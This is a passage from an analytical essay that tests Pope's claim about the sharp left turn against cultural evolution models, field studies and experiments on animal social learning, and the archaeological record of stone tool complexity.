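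The model has no separate term for the speed of individual learning. Fast learners might lower α by practising more or raise β by trying more variations. Either would help, but the ratio between α and β can't be inferred from a billion brain updates per generation. In the basic model, skill rises or falls forever. Mesoudi suggests letting α increase with the level of skill, since better fishhooks are presumably harder to learn to make. Skill would then stop improving when α equalled the other term, and a larger population would reach a higher ceiling.

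Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal people 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and multi-pronged fishing spears. Some of the difference seems to have arisen because Tasmanians lost tools they once had. People in Tasmania were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these became rarer from about 8,000 years ago and had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago. People kept making stone tools throughout, and these became somewhat finer.

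Henrich attributes this to a fall in the number of people who could learn from one another. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, assumes that men and women had different crafts, and leaves out children and old people. That gives 800 to 1,000 learners for a typical skill, too few for the difficult skill in the example above but enough for the simple one. He doesn't think the climate explains the losses. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego lived further south in similar conditions, and they had fishing nets, sewn clothing and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make.

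In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected the population-size explanation for Tasmania and its extension to other periods. According to Leiden University's summary of their work, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they found that the Tasmanian record does not match what such models predict. They also found no data showing that modern human behaviour emerged while populations were growing, or that a population's size directly affects how fast it innovates.

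Evidence from recent societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. But *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a tally by Collard and others in which more than two-thirds of all tests fail to support this effect. Several surveys of hunter-gatherers found that the risk of running short of food or other resources predicted toolkit complexity better than population density did.

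Henrich can reply that N is the number of people who learn from each other, which may be much larger than the group an anthropologist counts. That is fair and weakens the negative results, but it also makes the theory hard to test on prehistory, where nobody can count such networks. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found a further weakness in the mathematics. Population size mattered much less when they replaced the usual definitions of complexity with Herbert Simon's, which is based on how a system's many parts interact.

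The Tasmanian case is therefore too disputed to support Pope's argument. But the model's reasoning still shows that a people could lose valuable skills without any change in their brains or in how fast they learn.

### Why selection might leave the gain unclaimed

Kulveit objects to Pope's argument that if passing on learning is so beneficial, it should have evolved long ago. Many species already influence their young by means other than genes, such as imitation, hormones or the dams that beavers leave behind, so it would be surprising if such a large and easy gain had gone unused for so long. Two older results suggest how this could have happened.

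The anthropologist Alan Rogers published the first such model in 1988, in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* He compared animals that give up some fitness to learn for themselves with animals that avoid this loss by copying others. The following numbers are only an illustration. The right behaviour adds 10 units of fitness, and working it out alone takes away 4, so an independent learner always ends up with 6. Each generation, there is a one-in-ten chance that the world changes and makes all existing knowledge worthless. The first copier in a population of independent learners copies good information nine times out of ten, loses no fitness to learning, and averages 9.

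Copiers therefore leave more offspring and become more common. As they do, they increasingly copy other copiers, so a larger share of their information dates from before the last change. When copiers make up five-sixths of the population, they are right only 60 percent of the time and their average fitness is 6. Neither type now has an advantage, so the mixture is stable. Copying spread because it benefited individual copiers, but the population's average fitness is 6, the same as before anyone copied.

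Rogers's result depends on the assumption that copying only saves effort. If animals can also improve on what they copy, copying can raise average fitness. Still, the model shows that learning can pass between generations in most of a population without making the population more capable.

In *Why Culture Is Common, but Cultural Evolution Is Rare* (1996), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked when selection would favour a capacity for the kind of close imitation that lets skills build up over generations. In both their models, selection could easily maintain the capacity once most animals had it, but could establish it when few did only under much stricter conditions.

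Suppose an ape is born unusually good at imitation. This ability requires more brain tissue and a longer time to grow up. But her neighbours have no accumulated skills for her to copy, because accumulation takes many generations of good imitators. They can show her only what an ordinary ape could work out alone, perhaps with a hint from watching where others dig. With no benefit to offset the extra tissue and growing time, she probably leaves slightly fewer young than the rest. Over a thousand generations, apes like her might have developed skills well worth copying, but selection can't favour her for what her distant descendants would gain.

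Biologists call such a situation, in which a species' fitness has to fall before it can rise, a fitness valley. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a later simulation of how brains and social learning evolve together, produced results that depended heavily on the starting point. If most animals already learned from each other at the start, large brains and heavy reliance on social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85 percent accurate. If most began by learning alone, which the simulation's designers consider more plausible, the required accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. The designers acknowledge that they biased the model against social learning, so these thresholds may be too high.

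Accurate copying may also be harder to evolve than rough copying. In *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020), low-fidelity copying evolves when learning for oneself is infrequent and carries a fitness penalty, and it lasts best when traits are simple and problems easy. High-fidelity copying may need stricter conditions, which could be why few of the many animals that copy accumulate learning over generations.

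A fitness valley answers Kulveit's objection fairly well. It allows a very large gain to go unrealized for millions of years without implying that selection failed to favour a small step with an immediate benefit. But Pope can't simply adopt this answer, because it leaves open how one lineage crossed the valley. Enquist and colleagues suggest that individuals became more creative first, since selection can't favour a capacity for transmission before there is any culture to transmit. On that account, a change in individual brains came before the improvement in retention and made it possible. Alternatively, our ancestors may already have copied one another so much that the valley was shallow. Either way, something besides retention remains to be explained, contrary to Pope's view.

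### How lost learning can still steer selection

Pope's comparison of two generations leaves out the effect that learning can have on which genes become common, even though its content is lost. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this effect in 1896, and biologists now call it the Baldwin effect. Animals that learn a useful behaviour survive to breed, and some of them carry genes that made it easier to learn. If the behaviour stays useful, those genes spread, and later generations may need less and less learning to acquire it, without any learned information having to enter the genes.

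Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it with a short simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each of their 1,000 simulated animals has a brain with 20 switches. The animal benefits only if all 20 are in the right position, which is one of 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations.

Each switch has its own gene, which comes in three forms. One form sets the switch correctly for life, another sets it wrongly for life, and the third leaves it open to learning. At first, a quarter of the genes are right, a quarter are wrong and half are open. During its life, an animal makes up to 1,000 attempts, each time putting its open switches in random positions, and it stops if it finds the working combination. An animal with even one wrong gene can never succeed.

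Fitness depends on how soon the animal succeeds:

fitness = 1 + 19 × (unused attempts ÷ 1,000)

An animal born with every switch set correctly scores 20, one that succeeds halfway through its attempts scores 10.5, and one that never succeeds scores 1. Animals with higher scores have more chances to become parents. The young inherit a mixture of their parents' genes, and open genes are passed on still open, so the young have to find the positions of those switches for themselves.

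Without learning, an animal with 19 of the 20 correct genes leaves no more young than one with none, so the correct genes don't spread through selection. Even if one animal in a million happened to have all 20, it would have to mate with an ordinary partner, and their young would probably lose the combination.

Learning changes this. At the initial frequencies, about three animals in 1,000 have no wrong genes, and the chance that at least one animal in the first generation finds the combination is a little less than even. An animal that finds it has up to twenty times the usual chance of becoming a parent. Some of its descendants have fewer open switches and succeed sooner. With ten switches open, an animal has about a 62 percent chance of success within 1,000 attempts. With five open, it needs about 32 attempts on average and scores above 19. Animals with fewer open switches now have more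 young, so selection can improve the genes one at a time.

In Hinton and Nowlan's run, the wrong genes had almost disappeared after about 20 generations. Selection had found a combination using some 20,000 animals, where a blind search through single genomes would have needed about a million. It did so even though everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Learning sped up evolution early on but later nearly stopped it. Somewhat under half of the genes were still open after 50 generations, because an animal that can learn its last few settings in a handful of attempts gains very little from being born with them.

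So the learning of earlier species wasn't entirely wasted, although a strict reading of Pope's table would suggest it was. If the apes in the nut forest had all learned to crack nuts with stones, selection could gradually have favoured young apes with strong hands and a liking for hitting things. Over millions of years, such effects might have shaped much of what animals now find easy to learn.

But anything the Baldwin effect preserves has to enter the genome through differences in reproduction, so the limits on how much information selection can add still apply. All the learning in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, up to a million attempts in each generation, could add at most 20 correct settings to the genome. The effect also works only for problems whose solution stays the same long enough for genes to adapt to it, so it can't preserve knowledge such as where to find ripe figs this week.

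## Field studies and experiments on what passes between generations

The Baldwin effect works through genes, but some animals also pass on learning more directly, by letting their young follow or watch them. This conflicts with Pope's premise in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that death wipes out everything an animal generation has learned.

In his October 2023 response, Kulveit called this account of evolutionary history somewhere between speculative and wrong. His main objection was that so large a gain should have evolved long ago. A fitness valley may explain why it didn't. Kulveit also listed many ways in which parents affect their young without changing their genes, and the models can't show what parents actually pass on in these ways.

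Most of the channels on his list carry little that a parent has learned.

| Channel | What the young receive | Does it include anything the parents learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and teaching | Skills, foods, places, calls | Yes |
| Altered surroundings | A beaver pond, a worn trail | Sometimes |
| Hormones and conditions before birth | A body prepared for conditions like the mother's | Very little |
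| Epigenetic marks, chemical tags that affect how active a gene is | Stronger or weaker activity in some genes | Very little, as far as anyone knows |
| Microbes from the mother | Help with digestion and disease | No |

A trail can preserve something like a record of where an animal found water in a dry year. The useful gut microbes a calf gets from its mother don't carry that information. *Collective animal navigation and migratory culture* describes how moving animals wear down the vegetation, and how later animals deepen the path by following it, because that takes less energy than making a new one. The trail may outlast all the animals that first walked it. A beaver that grows up beside a dam inherits a pond, but it may or may not learn anything about building.

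### Mirror neurons and the capacity to copy

Kulveit relied most on mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about one neuron in ten does this. He took this as a sign that monkeys have a high-capacity channel for copying their parents' movements, and so could have obtained Pope's gain long before humans did.

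Neuroscientists have become much more cautious about mirror neurons. In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur (2022) concluded that these cells help with fairly basic visual processing, such as telling one kind of grip from another, and contribute to copying body movements as part of a larger system. They argue that animals learn to match the sight of an action with its performance mostly through experience. Researchers first found the cells in macaques, which rarely copy movements that are new to them. The cells also fire when the monkey uses its own hands, so the one-in-ten figure doesn't measure how much of the brain is devoted to imitation.

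Kulveit also recommended roughly estimating the channel's capacity, and this part of his argument works better. Suppose a young monkey watches its mother for an hour a day and recognizes, each second, which of 64 familiar actions she is performing. Identifying one of 64 actions supplies 6 bits, so an hour supplies 21,600 bits, about eleven times the 1,900 bits a day that Mollica and Piantadosi estimated for a person learning a language. This estimate is high, since a monkey may chew for many seconds in a row, but even a tenth of it would match the language learner's rate.

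Young animals can probably take in far more information from their elders than they ever use, and Kulveit's argument for this doesn't depend on mirror neurons. But nearly all of that information describes things the young monkey can already do. Its mother can add to its abilities only if she knows something it would not have worked out by itself, and the estimate doesn't measure how often she does.

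### What Pope and Cannell answered

Pope replied that the other channels are "at rough saturation". Suppose a young sheep works out 100 useful things for itself and picks up 50 more from its mother. It ends up with 150, as its great-grandmother did. The extra 50 raise every generation's knowledge by the same amount, so they don't increase the rate at which knowledge grows. In Pope's view, human culture does increase that rate, because the amount that people can pass on keeps growing.

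Kulveit doubted that the channels were full and thought it more likely that the drawbacks of passing on more learning would have outweighed the benefits for the animals. Under either explanation, the stock levels off, as in the simple stock model. Neither man claims that the stock grows without end in any other species.

The reply saves the argument but narrows what it explains. Pope had written that he saw nothing else to explain about the human rise. But if other species also retain some learning, someone still has to explain why their stock of learning stopped growing and the human one did not. Pope answered that his essay was not meant to determine why humans in particular are exceptional, and that the overhang need only be necessary for the sudden rise. Many other conditions, he said, may also have had to hold. Kulveit complained that the argument was becoming more general and harder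 to refute, which seems fair.

Cannell dismissed Kulveit's channels because none of them includes symbolic language, which he thinks was necessary to cross the human threshold. Kulveit replied that this would help his own case, because language would then be a discovery that changed what brains could do with channels they already had. He compared it to connecting a modem to an old telephone line, which lets the same wires carry far more data.

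A commenter on Kulveit's post offered a milder version of the premise, in which animals may well pass on some learning but later generations don't keep improving it. Field studies and experiments can test both versions.

### Herds that had to start again

In the late 1800s, hunters and diseases from domestic sheep wiped out many herds of bighorn sheep in the American West. Wildlife managers later restocked the empty ranges with sheep from herds that still migrated. These sheep carried whatever genes migration requires, but they had never seen their new ranges.

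*Is ungulate migration culturally transmitted?* (Jesmer, Merkle and colleagues, 2018) reports satellite-collar data from 129 sheep in four herds that had lived in the same place for more than 200 years, and from 80 sheep that managers had just moved. In the old herds, between 65 and 100 percent of the animals migrated, but only 7 of the 80 newcomers did. Managers had released all seven into herds established by restocking about thirty years earlier, where other sheep already knew the area.

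Migration benefits grazing animals because plants are most nutritious when young. In spring, new growth spreads across the landscape, often uphill, and an animal that keeps pace with it eats well for months. Jesmer and colleagues measured how closely each sheep followed the new growth by comparing the day it reached a place with the day the plants there were most nutritious. They placed each result on a scale between two simulated sheep, one that wandered at random and one that knew everything about the local plants. Sheep from the old herds scored about twice as high as the newcomers.

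The researchers added 58 sheep from four more herds and 189 moose from five populations, which had occupied their ranges for about 10 to 110 years. The longer a population had been in its range, the better its members followed the new growth and the more of them migrated. A generation lasts about seven years in both species, so these changes took several generations.

These results rule out a simple genetic programme for migration, since sheep from migratory herds mostly stayed put on unfamiliar land. They give less direct evidence of how knowledge built up over the decades, because the comparison is largely between populations of different ages on different land, and nobody followed mothers, daughters and granddaughters through a whole century. Two of the same researchers and a third colleague were later more cautious. In *On the interface between cultural transmission, phenotypic diversity,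 demography and the conservation*, Jesmer, Fugate and Kauffman (2025) still consider culture the most likely explanation, but they call it a hypothesis that needs further testing because so little other evidence has come in.

Their review does collect some supporting observations. Sheep that managers released among experienced animals began to migrate within a year or two. Computer simulations of mule deer, zebra and wildebeest reproduced the real migrations when the animals remembered the routes, but not when they responded only to what they could perceive. One population of caribou returned to the same calving grounds for at least sixty years, even in years when the food was better elsewhere. *A deepening understanding of animal culture suggests lessons for conservation* reports that young whooping cranes and southern right whales also learn routes or destinations from their parents.

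If the cultural explanation is right, an old herd's knowledge outlasted many generations of sheep and was lost only where the whole herd died. This contradicts Pope's premise fairly directly.

The amount of knowledge seems small, though. The largest landscapes that Jesmer and colleagues mapped covered 3,600 square kilometres, divided into squares 250 metres wide. Choosing one of the 57,600 squares takes about 16 bits, and choosing the right week in half a year takes about 5 more. A route with 20 stops, each with its proper week, would then take about 420 bits to describe, roughly one thirty-thousandth of what Mollica and Piantadosi think a person knows about a language. A herd that took fifty years to put the route together would have gained about 60 bits per generation. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how a sheep stores a route, but 60 bits is well within the range of limits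 on selection that geneticists have calculated, which runs from 1 to 600 bits per generation. On these figures, a herd's culture may not gain information much faster than its genes do. Culture's advantage is that it can hold details of a particular valley, which genes shared across a whole species are badly suited to store.

### Traditions and reinvention

Chimpanzees have a much wider range of local habits. In *Cultures in chimpanzees* (1999), Andrew Whiten, Jane Goodall and colleagues combined seven long-term field studies totalling 151 years of observation. The directors of the field sites recorded how common each of 65 behaviours was in their community and whether local conditions, such as a lack of nuts to crack, could explain its absence. After removing such cases, the team found 39 behaviours, including forms of tool use, grooming and courtship, that were common in some communities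 and missing from others.

The method works by elimination, so an overlooked difference in genes or surroundings could account for some of the 39. A more serious difficulty with using the list against Pope is that a habit can last for centuries in a community even if every chimpanzee works out the technique for itself. The Max Planck Society's *Learning from conspecifics* describes researchers who think this is usually what happens, and that an animal's companions only draw its attention to the right place or object. A young chimpanzee that sees its mother sitting among broken shells would learn that stones and nuts are worth playing with, and would discover the rest alone. Such a community would resemble the apes in the nut forest, and very little learning would pass between its generations even though the tradition never lapsed.

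Some traditions change over time. In 1953, a young Japanese macaque named Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream and brushing off the sand. Within ten years, macaques in her group were washing potatoes in the sea and dipping them again between bites, perhaps for the taste of salt. By the 1980s, some were stealing potatoes that others had washed, and some dug pools in quiet spots where thieves wouldn't see them. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) mentions these macaques as an example of a tradition that gains new variants. Still, a clever macaque could presumably have thought of any of these steps without the others.

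In a field experiment in West Africa, Kathelijne Koops and colleagues tested whether wild chimpanzees would reinvent nut-cracking. They gave one community stones and nuts over a long period, and the chimpanzees never cracked any, although a nearby community does so regularly. Scimex's *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use* notes that captive apes have started using tools without training, but they may have picked up the idea from watching people. A failure to invent something is always weak evidence, because a different group or another ten years might have produced a different result. Still, the experiment makes it less plausible that chimpanzees constantly reinvent nut-cracking.

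### Skills that nobody in the group had invented

In a stricter test, researchers give animals a problem that none of them can solve, show one of them the solution, and then see whether the others learn it.

In a 2024 study, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a puzzle box containing peanuts they could see and smell. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to find a wooden ball, carry it to the box and use it while holding open a drawer. No chimpanzee solved the problem during three months of access to the box and balls. The researchers then trained one member of each group, after which 14 others learned the technique. A statistical analysis of whether the skill spread along lines of contact between individuals indicated that they had learned it from each other.

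Bumblebees can do something similar. An earlier paper, *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023), used a box that some bees opened unaided, so copying could only have saved them time. The 2024 box was harder because a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, without reward, before it could push a red tab that uncovered sugar water. Three colonies without a trained bee had access to the box for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24. No bee in these colonies opened it, even after one pushed a blue tab all the way.

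The researchers had trouble teaching bees to open the box. The bees would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward beneath it, and training each demonstrator took about two days. The researchers then paired untrained bees with these demonstrators for up to 13.3 hours. Five of the 15 observers learned to open the box, though they had never received a reward for pushing the blue tab.

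All five successful bees had watched demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five observers whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned the technique. Only two of the successful bees opened ten or more boxes when they were later alone. The technique passed from bee to bee for three steps, with observers later serving as demonstrators, but the experimenters gave these bees further training in between.

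Bees and chimpanzees now appear able to learn from others what they could not have discovered alone, an ability some researchers had thought uniquely human. The test periods of three months and 24 days were short compared with a species' history, so an animal might still have found the answer eventually. People designed the boxes, worked out how to open them and trained the first animal. The experiments therefore show that the ability to learn a difficult skill from others is more widespread than its use in the wild would suggest. This fits Kulveit's suspicion that animals had the capacity to pass things on but lacked anything valuable enough to transmit.

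Bumblebees also face an obstacle that chimpanzees don't in passing on what they learn. A colony lasts one season, and only young queens survive the winter. Anything the workers learned would have to pass to those queens, and from them to workers that hatch months later. Pope's premise may be close to correct for most of what a bumblebee worker learns.

Van Leeuwen cautions in Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate* that his result comes from a single study and that people are far more inclined to learn from each other than chimpanzees are. People readily copy actions that seem to have no purpose, whereas chimpanzees mostly don't appear to. This matters because the useful part of a long recipe may not be obvious until the end. But in a later study, *Chimpanzees socially learn non-instrumental behaviour from conspecifics* (2025),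 van Leeuwen concluded that chimpanzees had adopted habits with no practical function from one another. The difference may therefore be in how often chimpanzees copy such things, and van Leeuwen suspects that the gap between human and chimpanzee culture has other main causes.

### Improvement along a chain of pigeons

In the experiments with boxes, the technique was complete from the start. Sasaki and Biro (2017), in *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, looked for improvement from one generation to the next. They repeatedly released homing pigeons from the same place. Some flew alone and some always flew with the same partner. In the remaining groups, the experimenters kept replacing an experienced bird with one that did not know the route, so the membership eventually changed completely, but some experience remained in the group after each replacement.

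These groups kept finding more efficient routes, and their later generations outperformed both the solo birds and the fixed groups. Routes were also more similar between successive generations of one chain than between different chains, which indicates that newcomers learned from the birds they joined. This counts against even the milder version of Pope's premise, that later generations of animals never improve on what they receive.

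Improving a route across generations may not take much intelligence. A pigeon flying alone settles on its own route, which is longer than necessary. If an experienced bird strays to the left of the best line and a newcomer tends to stray to the right, a path between the two will be better than either, and neither bird has to judge which of them is the expert. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, a simulation study, obtained the same kind of improvement from navigators without sophisticated communication or thought. In *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026) looked for the least cognitively demanding mechanism that could reproduce the experimental results. They compared strategies that require birds to recognize a good leader with simpler ones such as averaging, and favoured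 a cognitively simple explanation.

The chains of pigeons accumulated improvements, but a route home can't get shorter than a straight line, so the improvement had to stop as they neared it. Bridges and colleagues add that one pigeon could in principle have found the final route without any help. A shorter route also gave the birds no new problem to work on, whereas twine makes it possible to think of nets.

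### Children with a puzzle and adults with stones

Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, gave a puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four. The box had three stages that had to be solved in order, each giving a better reward than the last. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. No capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours.

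The children told and showed each other what to do, copied each other's actions, and sometimes gave away rewards they had won. Children who received more of this help tended to get further. Dean and colleagues saw nothing comparable among the chimpanzees or capuchins. The chimpanzees had twelve times as long with the same box, but most of what one of them discovered didn't spread to the others. The comparison isn't quite equal, since people built the box and the children had already spent several years being taught by adults, but it still shows a large gap in what a group does once one member has made a discovery.

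Thomas Morgan and colleagues tested what language adds when people pass on a skill in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (2015). They had 184 adults make sharp flakes by striking one stone against another, among the oldest known human technologies. Some learners could only examine finished flakes, and some watched a person at work. Others had a teacher who could adjust their actions to help the learner, one who could also gesture, or one who could speak. Each learner then passed the skill to the next person under the same rules.

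The participants produced more than 6,000 flakes. Teaching improved performance across six measures, and spoken teaching improved it most, but watching alone gave no clear benefit over studying the finished flakes. This partly supports Cannell, because speech helped even with a manual skill, for which a demonstration might seem sufficient. But teaching with gestures also helped, so the effect of communication seems gradual, and the experiment doesn't show a threshold below which no skill is passed on. The participants were also modern adults who had used language all their lives and had only a short time to learn. An apprentice who watched an expert every day for years might learn a great deal without speech.

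### Culture without a known ceiling

Evidence of this kind has led some researchers to look for the human difference elsewhere. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission is special to humans. Their argument also covers inheritance that doesn't involve learning. A young leafcutter ant queen takes some fungus from her mother's nest to start her own garden, and over millions of years the fungus has come to differ greatly from its wild relatives. The ants have an inheritance outside their own genome that has accumulated improvements for far longer than human culture has.

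Morgan and Feldman then consider seven other features that might set human culture apart, such as the routes by which it spreads and its effects on fitness, and conclude that the difference is its scope. The fungus can improve only as a crop, and a migration route can improve only until it fits the landscape. Human culture has no known limit of this kind, because people can combine what they know into new kinds of things, which present new problems.

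Morgan and Feldman hypothesize that this depends on an ability to plan and remember long sequences of steps with goals inside other goals. Someone who wants fish has to make a net, which requires twine, which requires stripping bark at the time of year when it comes away easily. A learner who can hold only two or three of these steps in mind can't learn the whole process, even from a patient demonstration. The ants are a weaker example for Pope's question than for Morgan and Feldman's, since no ant learned what the fungus carries. The pigeons and sheep are closer to what Pope had in mind.

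The proposal agrees with part of Pope's reply to Kulveit. Pope also says that other species' channels give a fixed advantage while the human channel's advantage keeps growing, which amounts to saying that the human channel is open-ended. Animals do not lose everything they learn when they die, but the children in Dean's study and the small amount of information in a herd's route suggest that the difference in degree between humans and other animals could be very large.

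But the corrected premise makes the speed of learning less important to the explanation. At Pope's rate of two updates per second, a sheep's brain makes about 440 million updates in a seven-year generation. By his method, a herd's culture advances faster than its genes if its members pass on more than one part in 440 million of their learning. A herd that teaches its lambs where to spend the summer could easily exceed that fraction. Bighorn sheep have presumably exceeded it for a very long time, but they have gained only a good route up the mountain.

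A high retained ratio can therefore last a long time without a take-off. The sheep lack a way for one piece of knowledge to lead to the next, so if they learned twice as fast, they would probably reach the same summer pasture a few decades sooner. If Morgan and Feldman are right about sequences of goals, the ceiling rose at least partly because individual brains became able to hold longer plans. That change in brains would then explain part of what Pope attributes to retention.

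## The archaeological record of when human capability rose

Humans gained far more than bighorn sheep from knowledge passed between generations, and archaeologists can roughly date the gain. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope says that anyone who knew how much learning natural selection had wasted could "easily predict" a sharp rise once people could pass on significant knowledge. This implies that the rise began when knowledge started to accumulate and was steep from the beginning, which can be tested against dated finds.

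The shape of the rise also depends on the kind of reserve that people tapped. Pope's reserve is a capacity to learn, which every generation has anew and which had always gone to waste. Once people could use it, capability should have jumped to a new level and stayed there, whereas a finite store would have yielded most of its gain early and then less and less. If people had gained a way to use the reserve but capability took another half a million years to rise, that would suggest something else was also holding it back.

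### From stone flakes to factories

Most of the Stone Age dates below come from *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026), which reviews what archaeologists know about hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). The dates for *Homo sapiens*, farming, writing and industry are conventional round figures.

| Years ago | What appears |
|---|---|
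| 3.3 million | The oldest known stone tools, at Lomekwi in Kenya |
| 2.9 million | The oldest Oldowan tools, mainly sharp flakes struck from a stone held in the hand |
| 1.76 million | The oldest Acheulean tools, including hand-axes worked on both faces |
| 780,000 | The oldest certain use of fire, with possible traces from as early as 1.5 million |
| 400,000 | Wooden structures, digging sticks and spears |
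| 300,000 | *Homo sapiens*, and widespread flaking from carefully prepared stone cores |
| 77,000 | Still Bay stone points, a southern African style that lasted about 7,000 years |
| 12,000 | Farming |
| 5,500 | Writing |
| 250 | Industry powered by coal |

Old sites are rare, so most of these practices probably began earlier than the oldest finds. Key uses the spacing of known sites to estimate that hominins were already flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago.

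Brains grew from about 450 to 1,400 cubic centimetres between the first stone tools and the first *Homo sapiens*, according to *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022). Tools changed much less. Hominins made hand-axes for nearly one and a half million years, or more than 70,000 generations. They added bone tools, barbed bone points and new ways of preparing stone cores, but a toolmaker from the beginning of that period would probably have recognised most of the stone tools at its end.

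Pope's account predicts larger brains and nearly unchanged tools in a species that can't retain its learning. Archaeologists disagree about whether hominins could retain theirs. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that hominins had ever lost the knowledge of toolmaking. Key also suggests that effective transmission may explain why early tools stayed so stable. If he is right, our ancestors passed on toolmaking for over two million years with little improvement, and could transmit learning long before their capability rose.

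*Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* defends the opposite view, that a hominin could in principle have worked out any of these early techniques alone. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* reaches a similar conclusion about the Oldowan. On this view, toolmakers resembled the apes in the nut forest, and an unbroken run of tools doesn't show that anyone retained anything. Pope's argument depends on something close to this being true, because otherwise he has to explain why the most durable tradition in prehistory led to so little.

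### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to find when toolmaking became too complex for individuals to manage without the work of earlier generations. They measured complexity by counting the steps in making a tool, such as striking a core with a stone hammer, turning it over or trimming its edge before the next blow. Scientific American reported that a 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia took three steps and a 10,000-year-old blade from Finland took 19.

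They then needed to know how many steps toolmaking can involve without cumulative culture. Chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo make brush-tipped probes for catching termites, in steps that include clipping a stem, splitting it and fraying the end with their teeth. Paige counted six steps, including one for restoring a worn brush. The researchers also used experiments with inexperienced stoneworkers and with flakes struck at random. Random flaking produced one tool with a five-step sequence and some passable hand-axes, which helps the case for reinvention.

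ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that until about 1.8 million years ago, tools took one to six steps to make, no more than the comparison cases. They took four to seven steps from then until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 after that. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens* existed and possibly before our ancestors separated from those of the Neanderthals.

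The date is uncertain. Paige's earlier dissertation dated the first tools with more steps than the comparison cases to about 1.8 million years ago, based on a seven-step sequence from one site. That is one step more than the chimpanzees' probe, whose six-step count combines techniques that one chimpanzee may never have used together on a single tool. Only 12 of the dissertation's 56 sequences were older than 770,000 years, so a few complicated early tools could easily be missing.

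Paige also tried to date the shift from slow to rapid growth in complexity. Using the counts alone, he placed it between 40,000 and 740,000 years ago, with 90 percent probability. Once he allowed for errors in dating and counting, and for the much larger number of recent sites, the range widened to almost all of the last 3.4 million years. The best-supported dates still fell within the last million years.

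Even if the date is right, growth after it was slow by Pope's standard. In Paige's data, the longest known sequence grew from two steps to seven between 3.3 million and 770,000 years ago, and to 19 by 10,000 years ago. That is about 0.2 steps per 100,000 years before the change and 1.6 after it, an eightfold increase. Paige's model, which allows for errors in dating and counting, gives 0.13 to 0.57 steps before and 0.4 to 7.7 after.

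Pope's figures imply that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. At that rate, the 30,000 generations of the last 600,000 years would equal three billion generations of genetic selection, or 60 billion years. Yet people lived by hunting and gathering for all but the last 12,000 of those 600,000 years, and most of their surviving cutting tools from that time are stone.

Converting steps into bits makes the comparison fairer, although the conversion is only an illustration. If each step is a choice among 32 techniques, it takes 5 bits to specify, so the longest sequence gained 60 bits in 38,000 generations, or about 0.0016 bits per generation. A culture with a thousand sequences for food, shelter and hunting, each growing that fast, would have gained about 1.6 bits per generation, which is similar to the traditional limit on selection. To gain 100,000 times as much as a species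 limited to 1 bit per generation, it would have needed more than 60 million such sequences.

Stone tools are a poor sample of what people knew. Wood rots, and knowledge of plants, animals and neighbours leaves almost no trace, so total knowledge may have grown much faster than the part preserved in stone. Pope could also argue that early humans passed on far less than one ten-thousandth of their learning, but then that share would have had to rise greatly over the next half-million years, and that rise would be the main thing to explain.

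The appearance of *Homo sapiens* doesn't obviously mark a leap either. Paige found little difference in complexity between our species' toolmaking and that of earlier or related humans. Six sequences from Neanderthals or the related *Homo heidelbergensis* had between 9 and 13 steps, with a median of 10.5, and 11 from *Homo sapiens* before farming had between 7 and 15, with a median of 10. A commenter on *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, however, calls it well known that Neanderthal toolmaking stood still for 500,000 years while that of our species kept accelerating. Paige's samples are small enough to hide a real difference, but nothing in the counts suggests that having our species' brain was enough to set off rapid growth.

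### How fast artefacts and animals change

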